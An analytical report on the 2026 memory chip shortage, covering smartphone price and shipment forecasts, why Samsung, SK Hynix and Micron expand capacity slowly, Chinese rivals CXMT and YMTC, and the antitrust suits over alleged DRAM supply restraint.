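People most often quote the August figures, when IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of the year. In the third quarter they fell 22%, to 255.3 million, which was still a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). This smaller drop helps explain why the December forecast for 2026 is a little milder.

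In February, IDC expected smartphone shipments to recover by 2% in 2027. It now expects them to fall another 12.6%, to 953 million, the first total below a billion since 2012, with an average price of $682. In November, Counterpoint forecast a fall of only 6%, according to GeekRadar. The change in IDC's forecast this year is a reason to treat both firms' numbers with caution.

Phone shipments are expected to fall most in poorer countries. In its May forecast, IDC (2026) expected 2026 shipments to fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa and 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800. Popal and colleagues add that interest-free financing, which makes a price rise easier to bear, is more common in rich countries. In August IDC expected iPhone shipments to drop 1.3% in 2026, and by December it expected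 Android shipments to drop 21.4%.

A rise in the average price does not necessarily mean that shoppers are paying more for the same phone. Suppose a market sells 50 phones at $200 and 50 at $800, for an average of $500. If 25 of the cheap phones disappear, the average rises by 20% to $600, even though the price of each remaining phone is unchanged.

This effect is large in IDC's forecast. Phones under $200 made up 533 million of about 1.27 billion shipments in 2025, and IDC expects them to make up about 180 million of 953 million in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). IDC expects the average phone price to rise 50% over those two years, from about $455 to $682. If the phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the rest averaged about $690 in 2025.

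| | Average price of all phones |
|---|---|
| 2025 | $455 |
| 2027 mix of phones at 2025 prices | $585 |
| IDC's forecast for 2027 | $682 |

On that assumption, the loss of cheap phones accounts for $130 of the $227 increase, or 57%. The average price of phones over $200 rises by about 17% in two years, far less than 50%. If the cheap phones instead averaged $100, their loss would account for 63% of the increase, and if they averaged $150, it would account for 54%.

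This split between higher prices and fewer cheap models is imprecise. A phone that cost $180 in 2025 and costs $230 in 2027 counts here as a cheap phone that disappeared, though its buyer faces a price rise. Conversely, a shift in sales from $400 phones to $900 phones raises the average price of the more expensive group even if no phone's price changes. IDC attributes the rise in the overall average to both higher prices and fewer cheap models.

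Prices of unchanged phones are better evidence that prices really rose. In September Apple added $100 to the US price of all four older iPhones it still sold, as iClarified's *Apple Raises Prices on All Older iPhones Still on Sale by $100* (2026) reports. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10% to 30% in 2027.

A shopper who can spend at most $150 is worse off than any of these averages indicate, because the 2027 average doesn't include the phone that person would have bought.

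### Inflation, tariffs and exchange rates

Official consumer price indexes avoid most of this problem because they follow the prices of particular products over time. When a product changes, statisticians try to adjust for quality, so a laptop that loses half its memory but stays at the same price should count as more expensive.

In the US index, software and computer accessories, a category that includes products with little memory, cost a record 14.5% more in May 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Business Times. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026), the prices of computers and peripherals rose at an annualized rate of 25% in the three months to October, which is equivalent to a 5.7% rise over those months. Smartphone prices also rose by a record amount in October, soon after Apple's September price rises.

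Tariffs are the main other explanation for higher American prices, since the Trump administration had raised taxes on imports, which include most electronics. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis attributes about 0.4 percentage points of core PCE inflation to demand for AI hardware and 0.2 to 0.4 points to tariffs, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026). Core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3% in July, so AI hardware accounts for roughly an eighth of it.

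Much of that effect comes from the end of a price decline that people had come to expect. Video and information processing equipment got 6.5% cheaper each year from 2015 to 2019, but 12.2% more expensive in the year through July 2026. A $1,000 computer would have cost $935 a year later at the old rate and costs $1,122 at the new one, a difference of 20%. Such equipment would have to make up about 2% of the index for that difference to add 0.4 points to inflation. An estimate that used unchanged prices as its baseline would attribute less of the inflation to AI.

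The choice of 2015 to 2019 as the normal trend therefore matters a good deal. It is also hard to separate the effects of tariffs and the memory shortage on the price of a single product. A tariff is usually a percentage of a device's import value, which rises with the cost of its parts. If more expensive memory adds $150 to a phone's import value and the tariff is 20%, the importer owes another $30 because of both the tariff and the shortage. Companies that absorbed tariffs in 2025 may also have waited until the memory shortage to pass them on, since customers had heard about the shortage and might blame the company less.

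Prices outside the United States help show whether tariffs caused the increases, because American tariffs don't apply to a console sold in Germany. Microsoft changed its Xbox prices worldwide, and graphics card prices rose across the ten countries in TechSpot's survey. The contract price of memory chips also rose more than fivefold worldwide. Tariffs can explain why an American pays somewhat more than a European for the same device, but they can't have caused a worldwide rise of that size.

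Exchange rates affect buyers outside the United States more directly, because memory makers set prices in dollars. If the memory for a phone goes from $100 to $400 while a currency that started at one to the dollar loses 10% of its value, the local cost rises from 100 to 444. The weaker currency accounts for 44 of the extra 344 if we calculate the memory increase first, and for 11 if we calculate the currency change first. Exchange rates can also distort IDC's worldwide average, which is in dollars, because a phone with an unchanged euro price counts for more when the dollar weakens.

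## Why memory makers add factories slowly

A memory factory started today won't make its first chips until about the middle of 2030. Samsung told investors in July that it takes more than three and a half years to get from the start of construction to the first wafers, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals*. For a new factory to ease the shortage of December 2026, a company would have had to start building it by the spring of 2023, when memory makers were losing billions of dollars.

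A factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS, and the owner can't get most of that back because only other memory makers want the machines, and they won't want them in a glut. The owner therefore keeps running the factory as long as the price of memory covers materials, power and wages, so the price can fall far below the level needed to recover the cost of the factory.

Prices fall furthest when several makers build at once. Suppose the world buys 100 units of memory and demand is about to grow by 10, enough for one new factory. Three makers respond by each building a factory that makes 10 units. Supply rises to 130, but buyers want only 110 at the old price. With the elasticity of 0.3 used earlier, the price falls by 43%.

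### The glut of 2022 and 2023

The glut followed a pandemic boom in phones and computers, and by early 2023 makers had about seven months' worth of unsold memory.

Micron announced in November 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and later cut further. SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung waited until April 2023 to announce production cuts. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 14.9 trillion won ($11 billion) and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won ($6 billion), while Micron lost $5.8 billion in its fiscal year. Hutcheson writes that conditions returned to normal by 2024.

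The losses don't prove that the production cuts were purely defensive, because they include depreciation on equipment the companies had already paid for. But a maker with seven months of unsold chips may gain very little from making more, because it will sell them months later at an unpredictable price. Internal estimates of the cost and expected price of each extra wafer would show whether the makers cut more than competing firms would have.

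SK Hynix's third-quarter results show how quickly things turned around. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*, and the later ones from Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*:

| July to September | SK Hynix's operating profit |
|---|---|
| 2023 | −1.8 trillion won |
| 2024 | 7 trillion won |
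| 2025 | about 11.4 trillion won |
| 2026 | 83.3 trillion won |

SK Hynix now earns almost eleven times as much in a single quarter as it lost in all of 2023. It could easily survive another bad year, but a badly timed factory would still be a poor investment.

### What it is worth to wait

Suppose a factory costs 100. It will be worth 180 if the boom lasts and 40 if a glut follows, and the two are equally likely. Its expected value is 110, so building now gains 10 on average.

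The company could instead wait a year and build only if the boom lasts. Half the time it would gain 80, and half the time it would build nothing and lose nothing. The average gain is 40, which is worth about 36 today at a discount rate of 10%. So it should wait, even though building now is profitable on average.

Waiting is valuable here because the company can't undo the investment. If it could sell the factory for 100 in a glut, building now would be worth 40, and it would have no reason to wait.

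The factory would open three or four years after the decision, so a year of waiting won't really settle whether there will be a glut by then. But if the year's news let the company predict correctly even six times out of ten, waiting would still be worth about 11, slightly more than building now.

Several changes to the example make it better to build at once:

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait a year |
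|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 |
| Building now also brings in an extra year's profit, 30 on average | 40 | 36 |
| A rival builds first, so a later factory is worth only 120 in a boom | 10 | 9 |
| The chance of a lasting boom is 90% | 66 | 65 |
| Contracts with buyers raise the factory's value in a glut to 95 | 38 | 36 |

At today's prices, a new memory factory would be very profitable. The world's DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter from a little over two million wafers a month, or roughly $29,000 per wafer. At that rate, a factory processing 50,000 wafers a month would bring in about $17 billion a year and, at SK Hynix's 80% operating margin, earn about $14 billion. If it cost $15 billion to $20 billion, it would pay for itself within about a year and a half. But chips from a factory started now will sell at 2030 prices, so today's profits are a reason to build only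 if they last.

Fear of rivals pushes memory makers to build quickly, but if they all do, they produce a glut like the one in the three-factory example. They would all earn more if they all held back, which is one reason people suspect they have agreed to build slowly. Even without an agreement, market power gives a large maker a reason to build less.

### What the makers earn and what they are building

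Evertiq reports that Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to early September, so memory that cost $13 to make sold for about $100. Net income was $37.7 billion on revenue of $54.2 billion. Samsung's chip division, which also makes processors for other companies, had an operating margin of 70% in the spring quarter. Samsung's phone, television and appliance businesses lost 800 billion won in the same quarter, partly because components cost more.

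All three makers are spending more on factories. In March, Micron said its capital spending would exceed $25 billion in fiscal 2026, more than the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). The estimate later rose to about $27 billion, including about $10 billion in the last quarter, and quarterly spending is expected to be higher still throughout fiscal 2027, according to Futurum's *Micron’s $250B U.S. Investment Finds Its Edge on Korea’s Memory Juggernaut*. That implies more than $40 billion in fiscal 2027.

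However, Micron's revenue has grown faster than its spending. In the quarter to May, Micron (2026) spent $7.1 billion on factories and equipment, about 17% of its revenue. If quarterly revenue stays at the $61.5 billion it forecasts for the current quarter, spending $40 billion a year would take about 16% of revenue.

Samsung reacted later. It spent 47.5 trillion won on its chip division in 2025, according to its *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). That is the same amount it had planned to spend in 2023, during the glut, as a copy of its results on TechPowerUp shows. The 2025 money went mainly to upgrading existing lines and moving them to newer processes. Contract memory prices only started to soar that autumn, so its 2025 spending is weak evidence that Samsung ignored a shortage, but it explains why little new factory space is opening now.

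The 2023 plan included finishing the infrastructure of one factory at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, and putting up the frame of another. A company can prepare to expand at lower cost by putting up a building during a slump and waiting to buy the machines, which cost much more, until customers appear.

Micron's opening dates show how long all this takes. The date for Taiwan comes from Manufacturing Dive and the others from Evertiq:

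| Micron site | First output |
|---|---|
| Idaho, first new factory | Mid-2027 |
| Taiwan, existing factory that Micron bought | Products ship by fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027 |
| Japan, DRAM expansion | Second half of 2028 |
| Singapore, NAND flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Idaho, second new factory | Late 2028 |
| New York, first factory | 2030 |

Micron announced the first Idaho factory in September 2022, as the glut was setting in, so its first wafer will come almost five years after the announcement. The Taiwanese site already had 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, but Micron won't ship anything from it until at least late 2027. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, told investors a new factory's output only becomes meaningful a few quarters after it starts.

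New factory halls also need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Every maker of advanced chips buys its most advanced lithography machines from one company, ASML of the Netherlands. If Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC all expand at once, they have to share ASML's output.

SK Hynix says more factories won't bring an equal increase in supply. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October call with investors, its managers argued that HBM and other advanced products need more processing and that finer circuits no longer add as many bits per wafer as they used to. Both points are plausible, since HBM uses about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, but they also suit a company that wants investors to stop worrying about a glut. If each new factory adds less supply, that is a reason to build more of them.

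SK Hynix expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, including on the first factory at its new site in Yongin, South Korea. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026, enough to pay for four or five memory factories. Keeping that money wouldn't bring more memory in 2027, because extra spending can't shorten construction, but the money could instead pay for factories that open in 2030, when SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue.

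Investors have often reacted badly to memory makers' spending plans. Bloomberg reported that Micron's plans overshadowed a generally good forecast in March. In July the shares of Samsung and SK Hynix fell sharply despite record profits, as investors worried about the cost of expansion and competition from China, according to Fortune (2026). But in October SK Hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day it announced higher spending. Its profit had also beaten analysts' forecasts by 8%, so the rise may have had little to do with the spending.

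Long-term agreements may explain some of the change, because they protect a maker if a glut comes. Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which a customer pays for its reserved memory even if it doesn't take it. Customers' financial commitments under them have risen from $22 billion in June to $32 billion, more than Micron's capital spending for all of fiscal 2026, and are mostly cash deposits. SK Hynix's agreements with 14 customers usually last five years, include deposits and an agreed price range, and cover over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, describes this as a break, for now, from the industry's booms and busts.

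In November 2025, Hutcheson wrote that he would be surprised if long-term agreements came back, and that they wouldn't be permanent if they did, because customers always want lower prices. The agreements came back within months, but they may not last through a slump. In the example, contracts had to protect nearly the whole cost of the factory before building immediately became the better choice. An agreement that customers can renegotiate in a slump offers much less protection.

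The agreements also weaken the makers' case for caution. SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029, including volumes still under negotiation. In the example, a company that is about 90% sure of a lasting boom should build at once. If SK Hynix's managers are that sure, only construction time, scarce equipment or a wish to keep prices high would explain building less than they could. But they may be less sure than they sound to investors.

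### CXMT and YMTC

The Chinese companies CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, are both expanding. Public investors in China own part of each and want the country to have its own memory industry, so they can accept a factory that loses money in a glut. They therefore gain less than Samsung or Micron do from waiting to build.

CXMT had about 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $17 billion. Its revenue appears to have doubled between the first quarter and the second, from about $7 billion to about $15 billion. No maker can double its output in three months, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. CXMT sells little or no HBM and probably has fewer contracts with price ceilings, so its average price would have risen faster than its rivals'.

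CXMT's share of the world's memory bits is probably between 6% and 9%. The lower figure assumes that CXMT gets about $3 per gigabit, close to the benchmark contract price, and the higher figure assumes that it gets the industry average of $1.90. Trade estimates from 2025 put its capacity at 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, or 9% to 13% of the world total. One would expect a company with older technology to have a larger share of wafers than of bits.

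CXMT's main handicap is that the Dutch government doesn't allow ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use these machines to print finer circuits. CXMT has to print its smallest features in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and yields fewer bits per wafer. CXMT is furthest behind in HBM. In 2025 it was still developing HBM3 while the South Korean makers were preparing HBM4, two generations later.

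But CXMT could help people who buy phones and laptops without making HBM, because it makes the ordinary DRAM that the big three have been neglecting. If it doubled its output and nothing else changed, world supply would rise by 6% to 9% and the price of DRAM would fall by roughly 18% to 25%. Even then, the benchmark chip would cost over four times its October 2025 price.

YMTC is closer to the leaders. It shipped 16% of the world's NAND storage capacity in the third quarter. NAND makers fit more data on a chip mainly by stacking layers of memory cells, which depends less on the finest lithography. South Korean media reported in early 2025 that Samsung had licensed YMTC patents on bonding wafers together, a technique for making taller stacks. If so, YMTC's technology is probably not years behind in every respect.

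Both companies were raising money for expansion before prices peaked. In September 2025, YMTC set up a company for a third factory project in Wuhan, with capital of 20.7 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion). In December 2025, CXMT applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, mainly for upgrades and research. That sum is about a quarter of the price of a new memory factory, but CXMT's quarterly sales are now four times as large as the planned share sale. The supply of machines, which also depends on American export rules, probably limits CXMT more than money does.

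New Chinese factories could either add to world supply or partly replace factories that the big three would otherwise have built. In the earlier example of building too little, three equal rivals stopped at a total capacity of 37.5 and a price of 62.5. Suppose a newcomer commits to 10 units of capacity:

| | Total capacity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Newcomer commits before the rivals build | 40 | 60 |
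| Newcomer arrives after the rivals have built | 47.5 | 52.5 |

If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron know a newcomer is adding capacity before they build their own, each builds less, and three-quarters of the newcomer's capacity replaces what they would have built. Once their factories are built, all of the newcomer's capacity adds to total supply. CXMT's growth is publicly known, so the three can take it into account when planning for 2029 and 2030, but they can't do much about factories already under construction.

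The established memory makers can also leave the cheaper types of memory to CXMT and concentrate on memory for servers. People buying inexpensive phones would then depend more on Chinese supply than CXMT's overall market share suggests.

### When the shortage might end

Forecasts for the end of the shortage range from 2027 to well into the 2030s. The longest comes from the chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese company that makes memory modules (Udinmwen, 2026, *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*). The head of Team Group, another Taiwanese module maker, warns of a severe shortage in 2027 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Two other forecasts expect a weaker memory market, which would be better for shoppers (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*; Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could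 turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

| Month in 2026 | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July | Samsung | Shortage worsens in 2027 and persists into 2028 |
| July | Adata's chairman | Shortage could last another decade |
| July | Investors, as Wang describes them | Oversupply possible by 2028 |
| September | Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 |
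| September | Micron | Much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, no date for balance |
| October | SK Hynix | Shortage through 2030 |
| November | Team Group's chief executive | Worst through mid-2027, balance unlikely before late 2028 |

The companies that expect a long shortage all gain from saying so. Customers who believe them will sign five-year agreements and pay deposits, and a module maker's inventory becomes more valuable when buyers expect higher prices. Still, Micron is paying for factories that will open in 2028 and 2030, which it probably wouldn't do if it privately expected a glut. Sigmaintell doesn't sell memory, so it doesn't have the same incentives.

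Small differences in assumed demand growth can produce very different price forecasts. Micron expects DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028. If supply grows 22% in a year and the price elasticity of demand is 0.3, the price rises about 8% if demand at current prices grows 25%, but falls about 18% if demand grows 15%. Nobody can forecast AI companies' demand for memory to within ten percentage points, so confident predictions of when the shortage will end deserve little trust.

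Futurum estimates that the industry will need 79% more DRAM wafer capacity by 2030 to meet demand, or about 16% more each year from 2026. It puts that near the upper limit of what announced factory plans can deliver. The estimate assumes that demand keeps growing, and forecasters disagree about whether it will.

The timing of construction makes a later glut more likely than one in 2027. Contract prices jumped in autumn 2025, so factories started in response will open in spring 2029 at the earliest. Factories started during 2026 will open in late 2029 and 2030. Howell (2026) also raises the risk of future overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for CSIS. If Sigmaintell is right about 2029, the makers' largest additions in years would reach the market just as demand weakened, and CXMT and YMTC would have less reason than other makers to cut back.

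## Whether memory makers colluded or acted alike independently

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all gain when all three add capacity slowly, and each can see this without talking to the others. A lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 accuses them of agreeing to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM, and a federal judge refused to dismiss it in November. High prices alone can't prove the claim, because American law lets competitors act alike as long as each decides for itself.

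### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that cuts its output on its own doesn't break Section 1, even if it expects its rivals to follow.

Suppose three gas stations share a crossroads. One raises its price by five cents, and the other two see the sign and do the same. All three earn more. This is legal, and lawyers call it conscious parallelism. If the owners had agreed on the increase beforehand, they would have committed a crime.

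Plaintiffs rarely find a written cartel agreement, so they usually rely on indirect evidence. Similar behavior alone isn't enough to prove collusion, and courts also look for "plus factors", facts that are hard to explain unless the companies agreed. One is a move so risky that no reasonable company would make it without knowing that its rivals would join in. Another is a complicated and unprecedented change that several competitors make at the same time, with no apparent reason other than an agreement.

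Plus factors matter from the start of a case, because a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it before anyone has to hand over documents. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. In most American lawsuits, a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible. But since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs who rely on parallel conduct have needed additional facts that point to an agreement.

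The standard is higher because searching through years of company records is so expensive that defendants may pay to settle even a weak case. But the standard also requires plaintiffs to show signs of a secret agreement before they can see the records that would prove it.

### The cartel of 1999 to 2002

Memory makers have fixed prices before. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* notes that Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and that Hynix paid a fine of $185 million in 2005. Samsung paid $300 million, the German company Infineon $160 million and the Japanese company Elpida $84 million. Their employees had agreed in meetings and conversations on the prices to charge large computer makers such as Dell. Micron was also involved but paid no fine, because it cooperated with the Justice Department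 under a program that spares the first company to come forward.

Buyers also sued. An American case from 2002 ended in a $345 million settlement in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*. PYMNTS reports that Samsung and Hynix settled in Canada for more than $38 million over purchases between April 1999 and June 2002.

These convictions make a new conspiracy easier to believe, but they are more than 20 years old. That cartel also set prices for particular customers, while the new lawsuit is about how much memory the companies make.

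### The case about 2016 to 2018

A 2018 lawsuit looks much more like the present one. Consumers accused the same three companies, which then had about 96% of the DRAM market, of agreeing to limit supply. A district court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (Bencivengo, 2022).

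In late 2015, Samsung tried to stop prices from falling by stockpiling chips, but failed. It cut output in the third quarter of 2016, and this time Micron and SK Hynix cut theirs one quarter later. Production then grew more slowly than demand until the end of 2017, and prices rose sharply. China's antitrust agency opened an investigation in December 2017. Two months later, the agency reportedly signed a memorandum with Samsung meant to moderate prices. During 2018, output grew faster and prices fell.

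The plaintiffs estimated that Samsung's cut lost it $47 million in immediate profit and 5% of the market. Micron and SK Hynix allegedly gave up $30 million and $27 million by not expanding to take Samsung's customers. The plaintiffs argued that no company would make such sacrifices without an agreement.

The court found a simpler explanation, that Samsung's smaller rivals copied the market leader because they could see that doing so would end the price war. Micron's chief executive had said publicly that it would be "foolish" for Micron to cut capacity first, which is how a follower would think. The one-quarter gap also fitted this explanation better than a plan made in advance.

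The plaintiffs offered eight plus factors, including the old convictions, but the court decided that even together they weren't enough. It found the complaint as consistent with lawful behavior as with a conspiracy, without finding the companies innocent. The lower court had reasoned the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022). The Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider in May 2022, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022), a notice from Samsung's law firm, O'Melveny. The firm's *Making History* adds that companies that had bought DRAM directly then dropped their own appeal.

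### The 2026 lawsuit

Fourteen individuals and three small computer businesses filed *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics* on June 25, 2026. They want to represent everyone in a similar position, stop the alleged supply controls and collect triple damages. Federal law generally doesn't let them collect damages because they bought from shops and device makers rather than from the memory makers, so their damages claims depend on the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin.

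*Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (LitNews, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the complaint and the judge's order. According to the complaint, the companies cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, and announced between April and June 2025 that they would wind down DDR4, an older type of DRAM. None of them meaningfully expanded its capacity for ordinary DRAM while prices rose by 697%. LitNews reports that this rise took 18 months, while Tom's Hardware reports a rise of roughly 700% over four years.

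The complaint also alleges that the companies acted "contrary to all economic and business logic", according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). This allegation addresses the test the 2018 plaintiffs failed, which required them to show that the companies had acted against their own interests.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the complaint, arguing that it was "essentially a repackaged version" of the 2018 case (Vickers, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*). They added that new allegations about the AI boom didn't fix the old defects (MLex, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims*).

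Judge Noël Wise disagreed on November 14. She found that the complaint plausibly alleged an agreement, though she rejected several of its arguments:

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| All three asked customers nearly identical questions from January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| All three locked in HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK Hynix refused similar ones for ordinary DRAM | Helps the plaintiffs |
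| Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand | Helps the plaintiffs |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted factories | Helps the plaintiffs |
| All three decided to leave DDR4 in the same quarter | Helps the plaintiffs |
| All three shifted capacity to HBM | Not enough by itself |
| The companies made public statements to investors | No better than in the 2018 case |
| The companies met at trade conferences | She didn't rely on it |
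| Three companies dominate the market | Neutral |
| The companies left DDR3, an even older type | Not parallel, because Micron kept making it |

Judge Wise had to assume that every fact in the complaint was true, so her order doesn't mean that any of it happened. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* makes the same point, and its headline quotes her comparison of the companies to "hawks flying in formation". She also had to set aside most facts the companies wanted to add, so a good defense can fail at this stage because it relies on facts outside the complaint.

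### The production cuts of 2022 and 2023

The companies argued that their production cuts were too far apart in time to count as parallel. SK Hynix and Micron announced theirs three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed about four and a half months later. Judge Wise decided that this gap wasn't long enough to defeat the claim.

The Ninth Circuit's 2022 explanation doesn't fit these cuts well, because this time the smaller companies moved before the leader. The plaintiffs can ask why Micron was willing to go first in 2022 if doing so was foolish in 2016.

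The most likely answer is that Micron lost very little by cutting production, because by then extra output would have joined a growing stock of unsold chips. In Fortune (2023), the head of Lam Research, which sells chipmaking machines to all three companies, described cuts by memory customers on a scale unseen in 25 years. Samsung's delay is also evidence against an agreement in 2022. If Samsung had promised to cut production too, it took months to do so while its rivals gave up sales.

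### HBM contracts and the closure of Crucial

Judge Wise agreed with the companies that moving to HBM proved little by itself, because the plaintiffs admit in their complaint that HBM was more profitable when the move began. She found it more suspicious that all three then signed long-term HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused to sign them with major buyers of ordinary DRAM. She wrote that reasonable companies would seem unlikely to do such things, and fail to expand when prices were at record highs, unless they had an agreement.

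But a seller that expects prices to rise has good reason to refuse a long contract. A maker that agreed in October 2025 to sell the standard 16-gigabit chip for $8.70 for the next year would have been getting less than a fifth of the market price by September. Samsung and SK Hynix have since signed long-term agreements with many customers, so they don't seem to have a lasting plan to refuse such contracts.

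The HBM contracts are harder to judge without their dates. A maker that signed before the autumn of 2025 was locking in sales of its highest-earning product. Signing at a price that earned less per wafer than ordinary DRAM would be harder to explain, though a maker might accept less in return for a guaranteed sale.

The closure of Crucial is weaker evidence of collusion, because only Micron did it and it took few if any chips off the market. Micron said it was scaling back a lower-margin business to meet demand from AI (Financial News, 2026), but the complaint says prices had never been better. Micron's margins on consumer memory have risen sharply since mid-2025, so the decision looks much stranger now than it probably did when Micron was planning it.

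### Delayed factories

Judge Wise compared memory factories to oil refineries, relying on a 1990 Ninth Circuit ruling in a petroleum case that said changes in refinery capacity are hard to reverse. A company that gives up a factory while its rivals build theirs can't quickly catch up, so giving one up during a boom looks dangerous unless the company knows its rivals will hold back too.

But reasonable companies sometimes don't expand at record prices. In the earlier example of underbuilding, three equal rivals stopped adding capacity sooner than many competing firms would have, without agreeing on anything. Even a company with no influence on the price may wait if it fears another glut.

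The dates of the delays would be better evidence. Postponing a factory in early 2026 would be much more suspicious than postponing one in 2023, when the makers were losing billions. The lack of new output by June 2026 is poor evidence of collusion, because a factory started when contract prices jumped couldn't have opened by then. LitNews also mentions delays only at Samsung and Micron, and Micron is now building in several countries.

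### The DDR4 exit

The complaint alleges that all three companies decided to stop making DDR4 within one quarter, while it was still in wide use. The companies replied that they stopped on different timelines and feared Chinese competition. Judge Wise noted that this fear "is not in the complaint" and found that the companies had offered no other reason for such a rapid exit.

Public reports support part of the companies' account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that competition from CXMT and other Chinese makers of cheaper DRAM had pushed Samsung and SK Hynix to move faster into higher-margin products. It also reported that Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would discontinue one type of DDR4 in 2025. If so, Samsung made at least part of its decision about a year before the quarter in the complaint.

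DDR4 was also cheap when the companies made their plans, and its price started to soar only around the time they announced them. All three then kept making it for longer than planned, which looks more like companies reacting to prices than a group following a joint plan. The plaintiffs' best remaining point is that three competitors announced so close together that they would stop making DDR4. The companies could have heard of each other's plans from shared customers, but that would need checking.

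### The questions to customers

Judge Wise gave the most weight to the questions that all three companies allegedly began asking their customers in January 2026. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) summarizes a Nikkei Asia report that the companies asked who the final customers were and how much those customers had ordered. In Tom's Hardware's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*, an executive at a GPU and server supplier says that they also asked whether the demand was real.

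The executive thought the reason was that some buyers order more than they need during a shortage. Suppose a laptop maker needs 90 units and expects to receive only a third of what it orders. It orders 90 from each of the three memory makers, 270 in total. Each memory maker then sees three times its share of the real demand and could build factories it doesn't need, so any one of them would want to know whether its orders were real.

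The companies attributed the questions to the AI boom, and the judge replied that the boom had started years earlier. That is a fair reply to their argument, but the severe shortage was only a few months old in January 2026, and companies have little reason to check for hoarding before a shortage. Such checks also discourage panic buying, which a group trying to raise prices would have no obvious reason to do.

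The similarity of the questions could still be important. Shared subjects alone would mean little, because any seller worried about hoarding would ask who the final customer is, but identical wording would be much harder to explain as independent action. The press reports describe only the subjects. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* says the companies were investigating customers "individually", but that doesn't explain where the questions came from.

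The answers would also be useful to a cartel. If the companies shared them, every company could see how much its rivals were selling to each customer and catch any that sold more than agreed. The plaintiffs haven't alleged that the companies shared anything. Judge Wise ruled that the plaintiffs didn't need such direct evidence yet.

### Whether an agreement could last

Each member of a cartel can make more money by secretly breaking the agreement. In the earlier example, buyers take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Three equal companies with spare capacity could agree to sell 40 units in total, a third each, at the monopoly price of 60. If two of them keep the agreement, the other makes the most profit by doubling its sales to 26.7 units, which lowers the price to 46.7.

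| | Price | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|
| All three keep the agreement | 60 | 533 |
| One company cheats | 46.7 | 711 for the cheat, 356 for the others |
| No agreement | 40 | 400 |

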